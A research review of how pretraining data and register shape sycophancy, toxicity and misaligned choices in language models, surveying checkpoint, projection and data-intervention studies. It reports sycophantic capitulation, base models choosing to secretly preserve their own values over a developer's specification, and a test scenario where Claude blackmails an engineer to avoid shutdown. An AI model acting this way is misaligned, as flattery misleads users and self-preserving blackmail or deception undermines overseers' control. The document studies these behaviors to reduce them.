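In Olmo 3 7B, a working direction for sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, about 13 billion tokens. It may have existed earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text. Directions from early checkpoints also made the finished assistant more sycophantic. But the directions for all four traits in the study kept changing. Their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining started at about 0.3, where 1 means identical.

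This is strong evidence that pretraining creates the representation, but a model can represent sycophancy without being sycophantic to users. For example, it needs some way to represent fawning to write a fawning courtier in a historical novel. In Apertus, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a working direction at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, while Huang and Cai measured little capitulation until SFT. An early direction therefore doesn't predict how much a base model gives in.

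### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues used a similar direction to look for the text responsible. They took questions with two lettered answers, one of which agreed with the user's opinion, and subtracted the activations for the disagreeing letter from those for the agreeing one. They then ran training examples through the finished model and scored each example x as

score = (a(x) − μ) · v,

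where a(x) is the example's average activation, μ is the average over all the training data they scored, and v is the direction with its length set to one. This calculation is called a projection. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than the average example does.

Pretraining text scored lowest in all three model families. For Olmo 3, the averages were −0.077 for pretraining, −0.021 for mid-training, +0.052 for SFT and +0.066 for preference optimization. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family came from SFT. In Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the top dataset consisted of mathematics problems that a language model had written around invented personas.

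Yang and colleagues add that the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. These counts may understate the effect of preference optimization, because it trains on the difference between two responses. In all three families, the preferred response scored higher than the rejected one on average, so preference optimization does push models along the direction.

Much of the gap between ordinary web text and persona data may come from their different formats, rather than from web text protecting against sycophancy and persona data causing it. The scores cover only the assistant's replies in chat data but every token in plain text, and the finished model processes the two formats differently. Subtracting the same average from every score can't remove a constant difference between the formats. The table shows some of the scores for Olmo 3.

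| Text | Format | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Persona-based word problems | Chat | +0.168 |
| FLAN, a collection of short tasks | Chat | +0.122 |
| OpenAssistant, conversations by volunteers | Chat | −0.016 |
| Tülu 3's SFT data | Plain text | −0.024 |
| FLAN | Plain text | −0.032 |
| Common Crawl | Plain text | −0.081 |
| Wikipedia | Plain text | −0.096 |
| Study questions generated from Reddit | Plain text | −0.104 |
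| Replies by Reddit users | Chat | −0.155 |

FLAN's score drops by 0.154 when it appears as plain text, about as much as the largest gap between stages. Many FLAN answers are only a word or two long, which distorts their scores and makes this comparison imperfect. Tülu 3's SFT data, which include several persona datasets, also score slightly below zero as plain text.

Format can't fully explain the scores, because the Reddit replies are in chat format and score lowest. People wrote both these replies and the OpenAssistant conversations, which score low for chat data. The direction may therefore partly separate the style of AI assistants from that of people. Yang and colleagues caution that human authorship shifts the scores of the Reddit replies.

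The persona problems raise another doubt about what the direction measures. In one, a farmer wants to check a news report by weighing his cows, and the response begins by explaining the calculation and doesn't flatter anyone. Steering tests also gave weak results for Olmo 3. Adding the direction raised its sycophancy score only from 27.2 to 28.0 out of 100, although subtracting it lowered the score to 16.2. The direction worked better in the other two model families, where adding it raised the score by 20 to 27 points.

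### What the results suggest about register

If sycophancy is partly in place before post-training, pretraining registers could contribute to it, but probably not equally to all four kinds.

Deference seems to depend least on the mixture. In nearly any register, a claim made early in a text makes the same claim more likely later. An encyclopedia article that dates a bridge to 1890 in its first sentence won't usually give a different year in its third. This would explain why every base model in the study by Yao and colleagues deferred, even though different companies had trained them on different data.

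Adding more interactional web text, such as forum advice, to pretraining might even make an assistant's advice less flattering. People who answer strangers online rarely validate somebody who behaved badly, and base models rarely do so either. But validation rates rose so much during SFT in all three families that SFT could easily erase the effect of a moderate change in the pretraining mixture.

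Capitulation is the form of sycophancy most likely to be affected by register because it requires an exchange. The jump in Olmo 3 came during mid-training, when the training data shifted toward instruction-like text, some of it conversational. But mid-training also added mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and Huang and Cai don't claim to have isolated which of these caused the jump. The projection scores aren't enough to identify the cause either. Among the mid-training sources, some mathematics scored highest and the questions generated from Reddit scored lowest.

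Apertus is evidence against a simple link, because its pretraining data also included instruction-style sources, yet it capitulated little before SFT. The data may have included too few such sources, or they may have contained few exchanges in which somebody objects. Measurement could also be part of the reason. Apertus's verdicts depended strongly on the order in which the prompt listed the two options, and a model that chooses by position will respond less to anything a user says.

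K2-Horizon already capitulated at the first checkpoint Huang and Cai tested, so their results don't show which training data came before the behavior. None of the four studies counted registers in the pretraining text or measured how often people in it change their minds when someone objects.

The register of the prompt also affects sycophancy. Huang and Cai rewrote their conversations from dialogue into a narrator's account of what was said, keeping the verdicts and objections the same. Every post-trained model they tested this way gave in less, so the tendency of these models to capitulate depends partly on the dialogue form. It is still unknown whether dialogue in pretraining text contributes to this effect, because no one has compared models trained on the same exchanges written as dialogue and as narration.

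## Changing pretraining text to change behavior

Several teams have changed the text a model trains on before post-training and then measured its behavior. These experiments come closer to a causal test than counting hedges or comparing checkpoints. Most changed what the text was about, and none changed only its register and then measured hedging, calibration or sycophancy.

### Text about AI systems

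*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The control model trained on ordinary web text. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most documents about AI, roughly 9% of the pretraining text, and other pages from the same corpus replaced them. The other two models trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, amounting to about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses the harmful option in one model's documents and the safe option in the other's.

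The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI that is designing its successor can follow its developers' specification or secretly preserve its own values. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
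| Harmful-choice documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Safe-choice documents added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind from each article question. They generated none from the textbook questions, so the 6% in the last row means the effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover. The scores near 50% are harder to interpret because each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore be partly due to worse comprehension.

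Both kinds of synthetic document came in the same forms, such as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Register was therefore roughly constant, and the 42-point gap between the last two models on the article questions is almost certainly an effect of content. A test of register would need to vary the register and keep the content roughly constant.

The effect on the models' general manner was small. On a personality test, the base models barely differed in agreeableness or the other four standard traits. Tice and colleagues suggest that their documents have a fairly narrow effect. Some of the 4,174 questions are about sycophancy, but the main results pool them with the other topics.

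Anthropic used a similar method on its own models, whose sizes it doesn't publish. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then fine-tuned the models on general chat transcripts. The control was only fine-tuned. In a fictional scenario where the AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

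The two teams got different results with fiction. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding about 12,000 stories to their documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories in mid-training, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion, and both did much worse than their usual documents. They note that the usual documents were more similar to the test questions and spent fewer words on plot. The tests may also explain some of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treats the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. If so, stories are the kind of pretraining text most likely to affect what it does next.

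The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* objects to both studies. Models are good at recognizing who or what wrote a text, so they may learn to treat synthetic documents as fabricated and give them less weight. The measured behavior did change, so the documents had some effect. But the objection also applies to any register experiment that uses a language model to rewrite pages, since rewritten forum posts might influence a model less than real ones.

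### Toxic text

The earlier paper *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further pretraining made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that they could still produce it when continuing a prompt. It raises the question of whether a model can ever fully "forget" toxic pretraining text.

Developers can instead filter out toxic pages before training. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and coauthors found that this filtering made models worse at recognizing toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. The same year, Tomasz Korbak and coauthors built human preferences into pretraining.

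Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan to pretraining data instead of filtering such text out. They combined a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, with varying amounts of 4chan text, up to 25% of the total, and trained two models with a billion parameters on each mixture. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

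| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering of activations | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

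Before any treatment, the model pretrained with 4chan posts is clearly more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it is less toxic, though only by about two points after SFT. With steering, the benefit is largest at 10% 4chan posts and shrinks at higher percentages.

Li and colleagues explain this by how separately a model represents toxicity. If v₁ to vₙ are the directions in activation space for n concepts, each with length one, the entanglement of concept i is

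Eᵢ = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

An entanglement value near 1 means that some other concept has almost the same direction, so suppressing one also affects the other. In a toy model, a concept's entanglement fell as its share of the training data rose. Results from the real models were consistent with this: simple classifiers identified toxic text from the activations more accurately when 4chan posts made up 25% of the training data.

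The same could be true of flattery. If a model has trained on plenty of flattering sales copy alongside plain descriptions of the same goods, post-training might find flattery easier to isolate and suppress. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the toxicity experiment can't show that it holds for register in general. 4chan posts differ from ordinary web pages in both content (many slurs and a lot of politics) and register (short replies among anonymous users). The models with more 4chan text also trained on more tokens overall. Adding the same amount of polite forum discussion to another model's training data would have helped separate the effects of these differences.

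### Changing the form and keeping the content

Kutasov and colleagues came closest to a pure register experiment in a side comparison. For each document in their sets about the constitution, they had Claude write a user question that a lightly rephrased version of the document would answer. They then trained separate models on the documents and on the resulting chats. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up fewer details about it. On open-ended questions about values and beliefs, they did only slightly better than the models trained on chats.

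Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining, and that chats mainly teach it how to use that knowledge. Chats might even teach it that the assistant makes things up when someone asks about its values. Register could therefore plausibly matter even when the facts in the text are nearly the same. But the conversion between documents and chats also changes the speaker, since documents describe Claude from the outside and in chats Claude describes itself. The tests also measured only what the models knew and believed, not how confidently or agreeably they spoke.

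*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes much smaller changes of form. The researchers edited the mid-training text of Olmo 3 7B, for example by changing the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer documents. They then trained the model on 10 billion tokens of the edited text and tested it on math problems. They conclude that such edits determine which words prompt the model to reason. But answers that began with "Okay" were more often right even before mid-training, and they kept this advantage after the researchers replaced that opening in the mid-training data. The same kind of edit could replace "I think" with "certainly" in forum answers, but this study measured only accuracy.

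*Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) used a chatbot to generate texts that vary topic, style or factual knowledge separately. Experimenters could use similar texts to check whether a model trained on rewritten pages has learned a new style, new facts or both.

The table classifies the main comparisons.

| Study | What differed between the models | Content or register? | Outcome |
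|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Safe or harmful choices in documents about AI | Content | Choice between two actions |
| Tice and colleagues | Stories or article-like documents | Both | Choice between two actions |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents and stories added or left out | Both, mainly content | Blackmail and similar acts |
| Li and colleagues | Amount of 4chan text | Both | Toxicity |
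| Kutasov and colleagues | The same material as documents or chats | Mainly register | Knowledge and stated values |
| *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* | Labels and set phrases | A small part of register | Mathematical accuracy |

The comparisons with clear effects on conduct all changed the content, and the two that nearly held content fixed measured something other than tone.

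### Whether biases follow the base model or the instruction data

Fine-tuning existing base models on different datasets takes less compute than pretraining new models on altered text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design to find where cognitive biases in models come from. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on two instruction datasets, Tülu 2 and FLAN. Tülu 2 consists largely of conversations between users and assistants, while FLAN consists of short tasks. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds.

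Each of the 32 bias scores compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one that invites the bias. To test for anchoring, for example, the researchers asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. The researchers used the 32 scores to measure how far apart any two models were. Models with the same instruction data should be close together if biases come from that data, whereas models with the same base model should be close together if biases come from the base.

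One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the models in the other group. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b,

averaged over all the models. It is close to 1 for tight, separate groups and close to 0 if the grouping explains nothing.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
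|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Base models explain the biases better than instruction data do, and the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fully fine-tuned. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. But the grouping is weak, since models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same instruction data.

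The patterns that persisted were often not visible in the base model. On one measure of belief bias, in which a conclusion's believability affects whether an argument is judged valid, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before any fine-tuning. After each model's original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, the scores of most OLMo models still fell and those of most T5 models still rose. The base models seem to have differed in how they respond to fine-tuning, which testing the base models alone would have missed.

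The experiment doesn't show that pretraining text caused this difference, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. Itzhak and colleagues considered it too expensive to train one model on two corpora. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts changes to a model more than full training does, so the results probably overstate the base model's influence. Their models' scores correlated only moderately with those of the originally released models (0.49 and 0.59). The cross-tuned OLMo and T5 models did not go through preference optimization, and no test counted hedges.

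### Does post-training override pretraining?

The stage-by-stage studies of sycophancy support the objection that post-training overrides pretraining, because it was mainly after post-training that models began to give in when users disagreed without offering an argument.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that post-training can make a model sycophantic even when the text used is not. Starting from Olmo 3 7B after SFT, they tried six alternatives to the usual preference optimization, all of which also contrast good responses with bad ones. All six produced at least as much sycophancy as the usual method. Removing up to 60,000 suspect training examples had little effect on sycophancy, although the same technique worked for other behaviors. If neutral responses can pass on a teacher model's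 sycophancy, counting flattering or deferential text would not fully explain where an assistant's sycophancy came from.

Post-training data also have their own register. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that SFT made Olmo 3 less able to play an impolite character but didn't suppress evil, sycophantic or humorous ones. They attribute this to the polite register of the SFT examples.

The usual reply is that post-training selects among dispositions a model already has. The persona vectors from early pretraining fit this view, since they still steer the finished assistant. So does sensitivity to how a question is framed. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports how often OLMo denied being conscious under five framings of the question. Before training, the rates differed by 0.4 percentage points. From the first billion tokens onward they differed by at least 31.6 points, and after instruction tuning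 by 89.6. Huang and Cai report that an anonymous 2026 study, "Learning to be fooled", similarly found that OLMo 2 began to follow suggested answers within a few billion tokens of pretraining and remained susceptible to leading questions. They list training interventions among the study's methods but give no results for them.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) combines the two positions, arguing that pretraining creates a mechanism for using hints in a prompt and post-training then adjusts it. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, a hint's effect was 0.074 larger on a probability scale after the final reinforcement learning stage than before it. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the increase was only 0.015.

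Huang and Cai found that a base model barely predicts which questions will make the finished model give in, except for five versions of Olmo 3 that skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning. For those versions, predicting from the base model removed 33–94% of the remaining error. Most of the overwriting of the base model's behavior may therefore happen during SFT.

The idea of selection is hard to refute on its own, because a base model can imitate almost any behavior, and nearly every trait of a finished assistant could count as selected. A stricter test is to change the pretraining text, give the models identical post-training, and compare them before and after:

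persistence = difference after post-training / difference before post-training.

A value of 1 means the whole difference remains after post-training, 0 means post-training removes it, and a negative value means the order of the models reverses.

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the control and the model with safe-choice documents differed by 36 points on the article questions before post-training. Afterward, with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the control scored 34% and the safe-choice model 9%. The gap was then 25 points, so the persistence is 25/36, or about 0.7. For the model with harmful-choice documents, persistence is negative, because it was more misaligned than the control before post-training and less misaligned after it. The toxicity results also reverse. On Toxigen, the 4chan model was 8.1 points more toxic than the clean one before treatment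 and 11.4 points less toxic after preference optimization, a persistence of −1.4.

None of these values is close to zero, which is the best evidence that post-training doesn't simply override pretraining. The negative values also make it harder to predict an assistant's manner from its base model. For example, adding forum text to the pretraining data could make the base model hedge more but the finished assistant hedge less.

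These values come from small models with fairly light post-training. Tice and colleagues used SFT and preference optimization but no reinforcement learning, and their safety examples were mostly about misuse rather than the behaviors they tested. They trained each model only once. Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence from stronger post-training. They ran reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness on several versions of a small Claude model, and the versions already trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage.

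Changing the text late in training can work nearly as well as changing it throughout. Tice and colleagues also tried adding safe-choice documents only in the last billion tokens before post-training, which took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The finished model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout. Changing register only in mid-training might similarly have much of the effect of changing it across the whole corpus, while changing far less text.

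Kutasov and colleagues also suggest that pretraining should matter most in situations that post-training doesn't cover, where a model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. They think Claude 4 misbehaved in the blackmail test because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, while the test had the model act on its own with tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation. Post-training covers ordinary questions and answers very thoroughly, so the register of pretraining text may have little influence on hedging there and more in unusual tasks. Standard tests of hedging and sycophancy rarely include such tasks.
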